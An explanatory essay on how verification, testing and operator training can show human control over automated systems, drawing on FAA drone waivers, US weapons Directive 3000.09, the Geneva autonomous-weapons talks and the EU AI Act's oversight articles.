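# Verification, testing and operator training as evidence of human control over automated systems

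## What human control means and how it could be shown

Human control of an automated system is the ability of the responsible people to direct the system, notice when it goes wrong, and stop or correct it in time. Rules for weapons, aircraft, cars, medical devices and high-risk artificial intelligence (AI) demand some form of it, though not always under that name. The standard in US weapons policy is human judgment over the use of force, which means that people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not mean that they steer it by hand. EU law uses the term human oversight for people who monitor a system in use and have the means to disregard, override or stop it. An operator, in the usual engineering sense, is the person who runs or supervises the system while it works. (The EU AI Act uses the word more widely, for the firms that make, import or deploy a system.)

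In the summer of 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let one pilot at Wing, Alphabet's drone subsidiary, fly up to 50 small drones at once. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) required the drones to follow preplanned routes inside a geofence, a virtual boundary, and to fly only in places with restricted access. The pilot's ground station had to show altitude, position, speed, battery condition and signal strength, and to sound or flash an alert if performance dropped, the control link failed or a drone crossed the boundary. Each drone carried an independent termination system to recover it safely if the main controls failed, and Wing had to confirm before every flight that this system worked.

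Pilots in Wing's delivery service have a similar job. Blanks, writing for the company in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, says they watch the whole system and respond to alerts, with no joystick or live camera picture. The FAA's *Final Environmental Assessment for Wing Aviation, LLC Proposed Drone Package Delivery Operations* (2026) covers a plan for up to 43 sites around Atlanta, each with up to 400 delivery flights a day, for a maximum of 17,200 a day.

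A resident under the flight path, or an inspector, might doubt that a pilot really controls such a fleet. Wing could point to the termination system as proof that somebody can bring a drone down. But the system wouldn't show whether the pilot would notice one drone in fifty starting to malfunction, judge correctly that it had to land, and act before it hit anything.

### Checking, testing and training

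Developers and operators have several measures for answering such doubts, and each answers a different question.

| Measure | Question it answers | Example with the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its written specification? | Engineers check that the termination command takes effect within the specified time |
| Validation | Does the system, as specified and built, do what its users need in its real setting? | Pilots try to find the faulty aircraft among fifty from the alerts they get |
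| Developmental testing | Does the design work, and where does it fail, while engineers can still change it? | Engineers cut the radio link on a test range and watch what the drone does |
| Operational testing | Can typical users do the job with the finished system under realistic conditions? | Ordinary pilots run a full fleet for a shift, with faults they do not expect |
| Operator training | Have these particular people learned to do their part? | Each pilot demonstrates the emergency procedures |

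Testing overlaps with verification and validation because it is one way to achieve both, as are inspection and mathematical proof. The difference between verification and validation shows when the specification itself is wrong. Suppose it requires an alarm within one second of a lost control link, and the alarm always sounds in time. The system then passes verification. But if links drop briefly all day and the pilots learn to ignore the alarm, the system fails validation even though the software has no fault.

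Training differs from the other measures because it changes part of what an assessor wants to measure. A course certificate shows only that a pilot attended, so evidence of control has to come from measuring what the pilot can do afterwards. The FAA asked Wing for both a syllabus that ran from programming the drones to abnormal procedures and a documented demonstration of ground and flight skills.

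Developers can also rely partly on a runtime monitor, a simpler, separately checked component that watches the system in use and triggers a safe fallback, such as landing a drone that is about to leave its area. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, often brings all the evidence together. According to *Drone delivery services*, a page by Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, Wing and a second firm, Swoop Aero, submitted safety cases with information on how reliable their drones were. Wing has since left the country, as Nelson (2026) reported in *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations*. Reliability figures belong in a safety case, but they concern the aircraft, and a claim of human control also needs evidence about the pilot.

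### Approving, supervising and launching

How much the operator must contribute depends on the operator's place in the system. A person whom engineers call "in the loop" approves each action before the system takes it, as when a nurse confirms every dose a program proposes. A person "on the loop" watches the system act by itself and can stop it. Wing's pilots mostly work this way. A person "out of the loop" only starts the system, after choosing the place, the time and the limits.

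The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) draws similar distinctions. It counts a homing missile as semi-autonomous if an operator selected its target, even though the operator may have no way to call it back, so a person can approve an action without being able to stop it. Where people approve each action, an assessor needs to see them refuse bad proposals, since someone who confirms everything adds nothing. Where a person supervises the system, their speed matters as much as their judgment. Where a person only launches the system, nearly all the evidence has to come from before the launch. It consists of tests within the system's operating conditions (the range of places, tasks, inputs and opponents it is approved for) and a check that the person launching it knows where those conditions end.

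A single job can mix these arrangements. Wing's pilot programs the routes, supervises the flights and may fly by hand if necessary. An intervention is any act by which an operator overrides, corrects, takes over from or stops a system.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They start from the premise that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. Later work on oversight has taken up their account.

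Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the supervisor's actions by default. Verification and developmental testing can catch the broken button, and Wing's pre-flight check of the termination system is a minor, routine example. The workplace problem is harder to detect this way. An assessor would have to use an operational test or records to find out what happens to a pilot who grounds the fleet over a suspicion that proves wrong.

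Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see that a risk is coming and which action would avert it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, split monitoring into having the right information, detecting the relevant signs in it and interpreting them correctly. Engineers can check by themselves that the information reaches the screen, but testing detection and interpretation requires people, so the natural measure is an operational test with faults staged at moments the pilots cannot predict. Supervisors with less power also seem to feel that they know less. In a drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than participants who had one. These self-reports do not show who would have caught a fault sooner.

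Self-control means that the supervisor can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. A supervisor who hits a stop button by reflex still has self-control, but one who is drunk, exhausted or too bored to pay attention does not. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles so dull to watch that a normal person's mind wanders. A twenty-minute demonstration is too short to expose this problem, which requires records from actual use and operational tests as long as real shifts, with a fault staged late in a quiet one. Long runs without trouble also encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem the system fails to report despite other evidence of it.

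Fitting intentions means that the supervisor wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests. Testing is least able to show this, because people tend to behave well when they know they are being watched. The remaining evidence is indirect: how often operators intervene, how much of a burden this is, and whether the job gives them any reason to care. Sterz and colleagues note that having to explain themselves may make operators more attentive, but may also discourage them from overriding a system if they must report every override. A supervisor's goodwill can also come under strain quickly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this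 ineffective and frustrating.

Sterz and colleagues think training can help with all four conditions, but a training record does not show that any of them is met. They deliberately don't specify how much of each is enough, because supervising a tool that ranks university applicants requires different things from supervising a factory robot. An assessor can therefore use the conditions as a list of what to look for, but a regulator still has to set the threshold.

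Sterz and colleagues argue that moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so a pilot who lacks any of these cannot fairly be blamed for a crash. Gaube and colleagues describe an "illusion of human control" in organisations that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

### The time condition

A pilot can meet all four conditions over a shift as a whole and still lose control in the few seconds that count. Gaube and colleagues model oversight as a loop in which a person monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, and every step takes time. The operator has control only if

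*time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to respond < time until the harm*

The clock starts when the fault begins, so any delay before a sign appears on the screen counts towards noticing.

Suppose a drone veers towards a power line and will hit it in 12 seconds. The pilot takes 4 seconds to notice, 5 to decide, and 3 to select the right aircraft and send the command. The drone then needs 2 seconds to stop. The total is 14 seconds, 2 too many, so the drone hits the line even though the stop button worked and the pilot made the right decision.

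An alarm that cuts noticing time from 4 seconds to 1 brings the total down to 11 seconds, one second inside the limit. If 11 seconds is an average, and individual attempts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, about three attempts in ten still take longer than 12. A pilot supervising several drones may also be busy with another one when the alarm sounds, and a two-second wait would bring the total to 13 seconds, over the limit. An assessor therefore needs the slow cases from a test with a realistic workload, not just the mean.

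Engineers can measure the system's response time on a test range. How quickly an operator notices a problem and decides what to do depends on the person, and experience does not always make operators quicker. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studied people supervising robots that explored an area, and found that experts left the robot to itself for longer than other participants did. One participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds when a robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. Waiting that long is sensible with a stuck robot, but it would leave little or no time to avoid a power line 12 seconds away.

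The other way to satisfy the inequality is to delay the harm. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes that a remotely supervised ship perform a single cautious fallback manoeuvre after an alert until a human overrides it, which the human can do at any time. A drone that hovered at the first sign of trouble might give its operator 30 seconds instead of 12, provided that hovering was safe there. The hope is that one person could then supervise several ships, but the trials involved only one, and the researchers knew of no published demonstration of one operator robustly supervising several under realistic conditions.

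The US weapons directive sets a time limit of this kind when it defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

### What can change after a test

Any test examines one version of a system, in one setting, with one group of people. The system, its surroundings, its opponents and its operators can all change afterwards, and checking one of them may miss a change in another.

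The system changes when developers update it or when it keeps learning in use. The FAA counted software upgrades as maintenance, and after any maintenance a Wing drone had to make a functional test flight before it could fly under the waiver again. Such a flight would reveal a drone that no longer held its course, but would be less likely to reveal that the new version's alert wording confuses the pilot. Engineers use the term "adaptive behaviour" for changes in what a system does after testing, whether they come from learning, updates, or responses to new situations, opponents or the test itself.

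A system's surroundings can change even if the system doesn't. The company may move it to a new city, or a crane may go up beside an old route. For this kind of reason, the FAA limited Wing's waiver to the locations in the company's application. A subtler version of the problem is model drift, a loss of accuracy over time that can occur as the data a machine-learning system receives start to differ from its training data.

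An opponent who jams a drone's control link or feeds it a false position will deliberately adapt, looking for cases that the testers left out. A long record of safe flights in bad weather is therefore weak evidence of how the drone will perform on its first flight against a capable jammer.

Operators who stay in post get used to the system, forget procedures they never need, and take on more aircraft. New operators also arrive, sometimes with different qualifications. In 2025 the FAA proposed a rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, under which "flight coordinators" would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, they would not need an FAA pilot certificate. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. If the rule takes effect as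 proposed, a test in which certified pilots managed 50 drones will not show an inspector how well coordinators without the certificate would manage them.

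## What weapons rules require to be demonstrated

An armed force usually has to approve a weapon before any enemy has tried to defeat it, so most of the evidence that people will control it has to come from design reviews, tests and training. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets out what this evidence should cover. It applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which should engage only targets that an operator has selected.

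### The standard in Directive 3000.09

Designers of both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", but it lists the work that should support a claim to have met this requirement. Engineers verify and validate the hardware and software, testers run realistic developmental and operational tests, and the armed services establish training, doctrine and tactics. This work must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it is robust enough to minimise failures. The weapon must also complete each attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended, or else break off or get the operator's input before continuing.

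Performance against an adaptive enemy is probably the hardest of these to test. Suppose a weapon recognises tanks by their heat. A team playing the enemy might hide the tanks under wet tarpaulins and light fires beside wooden decoys. If the team has to use the same decoys in every trial, the results will mostly measure how well the weapon handles those decoys. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive referred only to "adaptive adversaries". The 2023 version adds that they take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testers don't have to prepare for every conceivable trick, but somebody has to decide which tricks are practicable.

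The directive defines failure broadly, including human error and faulty interaction between people and machines as well as jamming, decoys and software faults. A service therefore can't exclude a crew's misreading of a display. The directive defines minimising failures more loosely, as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission. It specifies that this does not mean preventing unintended attacks by never firing the weapon.

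The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators". It should make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Checking this takes trained operators as well as engineers. Because the standard applies to trained operators, a display that confuses a newcomer may pass if the training explains it.

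The services must certify that operators have been trained in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and tactics, and must review that training periodically. After training, operators and commanders should understand what the weapon can and cannot do, including when an enemy interferes with it. The directive does not require a demonstration that this training supports human judgment until the last review before the weapon enters use.

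### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 directive stated that testing and training "will ensure" the desired behaviour, while the 2023 directive states that they "will provide sufficient confidence" in it. However, the 2023 directive's section on testing still gives the aim of testing as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

The newer wording is the more accurate account of what a test can do. Suppose a service runs 30 independent, realistic trials and the weapon never attacks a wrong target. If the true rate of wrong attacks per trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is

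*(1 − p)³⁰*

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. So at 95% confidence, 30 clean trials rule out only error rates above roughly one in ten. Ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 clean trials, and rates above 0.1% take 2,995. These figures hold only if the weapon meets the same mix of conditions in war as in the trials, and an adaptive enemy will try to prevent that.

Applying the word "sufficient" requires a figure, which the directive does not give. It asks for evidence in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack could do, so a weapon with a large warhead should need more evidence than one that jams a radio. It also makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, so the department treated those thresholds as still needing research.

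### The two senior reviews

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding (making it available for operational use). The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second. Under the directive, they "verify" the points below. Here the word means "confirm", which is broader than checking a system against its specification.

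| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators the capabilities they need to exercise it | The service has demonstrated that the system, interface, doctrine, tactics and training allow it |
| Limits on an attack | The design keeps attacks within the intended time, area and other limits, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate item |
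| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
| Safety and security | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests assess performance under those conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
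| Training | No separate item | Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them to understand the system's limits |
| Interface | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand it, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles for AI | Use of the AI will be consistent with those principles |
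| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review covers designs and plans, because there may be no finished weapon to test. Evidence about operators is required only at the second review, when the department has already spent most of the development money and rejecting the weapon is expensive. Reviewers at that stage confirm that the tests assess performance under realistic conditions, but the testing item does not set a score that the weapon must reach. A reviewer who wanted to reject a weapon for poor results would have to rely on the more general item on human judgment, or on the one about minimising failures.

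Fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use, so a service can't avoid the second review by calling a weapon experimental. A substantially changed weapon also needs new approval. When the 2023 version came out, the trade news site Breaking Defense reported that the document had grown from 15 pages to 24 and now included a flowchart and a working group to support the reviewers. The advocates and experts interviewed for that report saw no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

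### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that defend bases, or vehicles and vessels with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging equipment;
- similar weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

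These weapons are exempt only from the review by senior officials outside the programme. They must still meet the general requirements for testing, interfaces and training.

Defensive weapons may be the only way a ship's crew can stop a volley of missiles, which is the argument for exempting them, but they also leave their supervisors the least time to intervene. A missile that travels at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds, and an operator has to notice and stop a wrong engagement within that time. Limiting the exemption to weapons that target equipment still leaves people in danger, because an aircraft counts as equipment even with a pilot inside. Patriot air-defence batteries, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, would probably qualify for the exemption today.

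The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not count as such a group, so a weapon sent to find and attack any tank of that model is autonomous and needs review. Homing missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen target. The exemption for these missiles therefore depends partly on how well crews have learned those tactics.

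The 2012 directive also required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select new targets for themselves if communications failed. The 2023 directive has no separate clause on this, although a weapon designed to switch to choosing its own targets would no longer qualify as semi-autonomous.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Software that proposes targets to a human staff can fall into the last group, even if the staff accept nearly everything it proposes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should treat the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would at least bring the staff's approvals within the scope of operational testing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous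 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants the existing definitions updated and describes a debate with no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews. In 2012 the Department of Defense excluded the legal review from this waiver, but the 2023 waiver clause drops that exception. The change may have little practical effect, because the waiver covers only the rules on senior review. A separate paragraph still requires the services to have a legal review carried out when they acquire or modify a weapon, and the duties to test and train also fall outside the waiver. An urgent programme that receives a waiver loses an outside check on whether it has done these things, at a time when it is under the most pressure to hurry.

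### The 2026 order to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered that Directive 3000.09 be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year. The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one.

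The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision might contain. Its general policy is to speed up AI adoption and remove unnecessary barriers, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. This is close to human control, although the definition does not specify that the correction must come in time. It defines robustness to include maintaining a level of performance outside the intended operating conditions, which would be hard for a test team to demonstrate because there is no complete list of those other conditions. The memorandum does not use the directive's phrase about human judgment over the use of force.

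The White House also ordered standard methods, due within 120 days, for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI in national security, and a training curriculum on what AI systems can and can't do. If the methods specify how to test people together with the AI, they could affect the evidence of human control more than new wording in the directive would. Under the memorandum, officials are to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so it is unclear how much of them the public will see.

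Agencies must also make sure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Arms Control Today reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon had taken coercive action in February and March against Anthropic, an AI company that had refused contract changes removing safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Without restrictions from the supplier, the military has to rely more on its own tests and reviews.

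Congress could put requirements of this kind into law. A statute would be more durable than the directive, which the department can rewrite or waive by itself. The Senate committee's rules on AI and autonomous weapons are in its version of the 2027 defence act, and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed have sponsored a bill on the subject. The House writes its own version of the act, and both chambers must agree on a single text before the president can sign it. They were still working on the act in early December 2026.

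A written requirement does not guarantee compliance. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog found that AI weapons and projects at the Pentagon did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included target recognition. This finding is a reason to ask for the test results as well as the policy, though it does not show that operators lack control of those weapons.

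### Legal review of new weapons

Legal review has a basis in international law as well as Pentagon policy. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol and conducts its reviews under its own rules.

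A reviewer first asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. The reviewer then asks whether the weapon, in its normal, expected use, causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects as the law requires. The answers for a rifle depend largely on the bullet's design and the barrel's accuracy, while those for an autonomous weapon depend largely on how well its software tells targets from other objects, in what surroundings it can do so, and what limits operators set before launch.

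A weapon that homes in on enemy radars might pick the correct target in 98 of 100 desert trials. A lawyer could infer little from those trials about how it would perform on a coast with a civilian airport and dozens of fishing boats, all with radars. The lawyer might approve the weapon for the desert only, or ask for more trials. Either way, the legal conclusion can't be more reliable than the engineering evidence it rests on, and Article 36 does not specify how much evidence is enough, who should gather it or how.

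It also does not require a state to publish the result. An outsider who learns that a weapon has passed review usually knows little more than that the government was satisfied.

A weapon can also pass the review without giving its operator any means of intervention. Artillery shells, for example, are lawful even though nobody can recall them once fired. The review covers the weapon and its expected use, while the people who plan and order an attack remain responsible for judging whether that attack is lawful. Evidence that they can judge this well with an autonomous weapon has to come from the kind of operational tests and training that Directive 3000.09 describes.

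### The Geneva negotiations

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, are considering, among other questions, whether international law should require such tests and training. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years. Their expert group has worked from a draft known as the rolling text, which covers testing weapons and training the people who use them.

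States disagree over whether these passages should impose duties or make recommendations. If testing were a duty, a government that fielded an untested weapon would break the agreement even if the weapon never hit a civilian, whereas other states could only criticise a government for ignoring a recommendation. If the duty required only "adequate" testing, each government would still decide for itself what was adequate and might keep the results secret.

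According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. Russia had earlier argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Most participating governments replied that the drafters of the laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

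Russia's argument is partly right. A state that uses a weapon unable to distinguish soldiers from civilians breaks existing law, whatever the weapon's software. But existing law mostly covers the weapon and the attack, and contains little on how many trials a state should run or what operators should be able to do before they use the weapon. Supporters of a treaty can fairly point to this gap, though a treaty would fill it only if its text were specific.

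The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Since 2021 it has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, along with effective supervision and timely intervention. Much of this would be easier to check than a general standard of judgment. Testers can measure whether a weapon stays inside a ten-kilometre circle and shuts down after an hour, but they would need to include people in the test to find out whether supervision was effective.

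Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants new law and prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people. During the November 2026 review conference, it published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 states more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

The conference could decide only by consensus, so every state had a veto. Løvold (2026), who wanted a treaty, recounts the last days in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and a heavily qualified sentence suggested that the new protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law. At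 about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates saw a version that still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the reference to negotiating and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed.

The parties agreed on 21 November to have the expert group "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but postponed deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, Jurist reported, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to seek a treaty elsewhere. This forum is unlikely to produce a binding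 duty to test these weapons or train their operators before the end of 2028, and a single state can still block one after that.

### Is "appropriate" too vague to verify?

Critics of the American standard can argue that nobody can check a weapon against a word like "appropriate". A test needs a result that would count as failure, and unless a programme specifies the level of judgment required, almost any result can count as a success.

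The United States answered an objection of this kind in a 2018 paper for the Geneva expert group, arguing that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon. The right level varies with the weapon, the setting and the type of warfare, and can differ between functions of the same weapon.

The kind of human control that is practical depends on the weapon. A gun that defends a ship against missiles would often fire too late if a sailor had to approve every shot, so a rule requiring individual approval would make it useless. The sensible point for human judgment is the decision to switch the gun to automatic, together with a chance to stop it. The operator of a drone that circles for an hour looking for vehicles to attack may have minutes to study a vehicle before an attack, so a rule loose enough for the gun would require far too little of that operator.

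But the reply only rules out a single level for every system. Each programme could still write down its own level before testing begins. The drone programme might require ordinary operators, late in a normal shift, to reject at least 95 of 100 staged wrong targets before the weapon fires, while still approving most of the right ones. The gun programme might require crews to recognise a friendly aircraft and cease fire within eight seconds in nearly every trial. These numbers are invented, and choosing real ones would be difficult, but a test could show whether a crew had met them.

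The directive allows this approach but does not require it. It calls for "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts of a weapon that do not involve AI, and for putting the department's ethical principles for AI into practice. It does not require a programme to express human judgment as measured operator performance, or to set the pass mark before the results are known. Unless a programme does both, the objection about vagueness holds, because the service that wants the weapon can decide afterwards what was appropriate, and the senior reviewers have no agreed figure with which to contradict it.

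One reason to keep such figures secret is that an enemy who knew a crew needed eight seconds to cease fire could plan around the delay. Independent testers and members of Congress with security clearances could still see the figures even if they were secret.

"Meaningful human control" has the same weakness, and testers would still not know what to measure if a treaty adopted it. Under either phrase, a test result also applies only to the use the testers had in mind. The directive requires commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and operator training. If a commander moves the drone from open desert to a town, its operators may have seconds to judge a vehicle they once watched for minutes, and their test result of 95 out of 100 no longer shows that they can do it.

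## What civil rules require to be demonstrated

The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. It requires "effective" oversight of civil systems it classes as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants or identifies faces, and AI safety components in certain products. A test team would find "effective" about as hard to apply as "appropriate" in Directive 3000.09. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and cars faced similar questions before the Act, and some of their rules come closer to requiring a measurement of what people can do.

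### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 concerns the provider. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the system to be designed so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

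The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when staff follow the instructions.

Suppose a software firm sells a supermarket chain a program that ranks job applicants. The firm can show that a recruiter can open a rejected application, see what lowered its score and put the applicant back on the list, but not that the chain's own recruiter will do so with 400 applications to review in an afternoon. The chain chooses the recruiter and the workload, but may never have seen the firm's tests. Neither article expressly requires the two companies to test the recruiter and the program together.

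Article 9, on risk management, partly fills this gap. Providers must test that a high-risk system meets all the Act's requirements for such systems, including those on oversight, and must set metrics and thresholds before testing. On this point the Act is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which lets a programme choose its pass mark after seeing the results. But Article 9 doesn't require any metric to measure what people do. A provider could measure how long a stop command takes to work, but not how often people give the command when it is needed.

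The provider assesses its own compliance for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An independent "notified body" must assess a biometric system unless the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards. If AI is part of a product that already needs outside assessment, such as many medical devices, the body that assesses the product also assesses the AI. The provider's assessment of its oversight measures goes into the technical documentation, as VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) explains, and authorities can demand to see it.

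No equivalent assessor certifies the deployer's staff before they start work. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies asked for proof of oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person is competent or has time to do the job.

### The abilities in Article 14(4)

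Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable a system's overseers to do. An assessor could look for each ability in two ways.

| Ability | Evidence that the means exist | Evidence that people can use them |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The manual lists known weaknesses and the screen shows the system's status | Supervisors notice staged faults |
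| Remain aware of automation bias | Training material warns against it | Supervisors reject wrong recommendations planted among right ones |
| Interpret the output correctly | Each score comes with an explanation | Supervisors draw the right conclusions from sample outputs |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The override works | Supervisors override bad outputs and leave good ones alone |
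| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The stop button works | Supervisors press it in time |

A provider could argue that the middle column is enough, because the Act requires only that people be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate". A regulator could reply that a control does not enable people if most of them fail to use it in time. The regulator's reading seems better, since "effectively" in Article 14(1) would otherwise add very little. No authority has had to decide this, because Article 14 does not apply yet.

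The item on automation bias is the weakest of the five, because a recruiter can know that people tend to over-rely on rankings and still do so. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the Act should require only awareness of the bias rather than regulate the risk directly. They also object that the Act's focus on providers neglects the setting in which people use a system, which the deployer largely determines.

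Giving someone the right to stop a system also requires thinking about what happens when it stops. Spain's AI supervisor uses a smart insulin pump as an example in its guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025). A pump that stops may leave a patient without insulin for hours, so its safe state might be a fixed dose that a doctor has set in advance. Only a test with patients would show whether they recognise when to switch to it.

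### Two reviewers for a face match

Remote biometric identification compares people's faces or other physical traits with those in a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it.

The benefit of having two people check each match "separately" depends on how independent their mistakes are. Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches, and a typical reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of them. One reviewer would let through 100. Two reviewers whose mistakes were independent would let through about 10. But if the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, or the second can see that the first has already agreed, the number could be close to 100. An assessor would therefore need to give both reviewers the same false matches and count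 how many both confirm.

The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. A police force may not have time to find two qualified reviewers during a search, but using the exception removes a safeguard and makes it more important to know the single reviewer's error rate.

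### AI literacy after the 2026 amendment

Article 4 of the AI Act applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation adopted on 8 July 2026, reduced this duty. They must now take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the old and new wording together.

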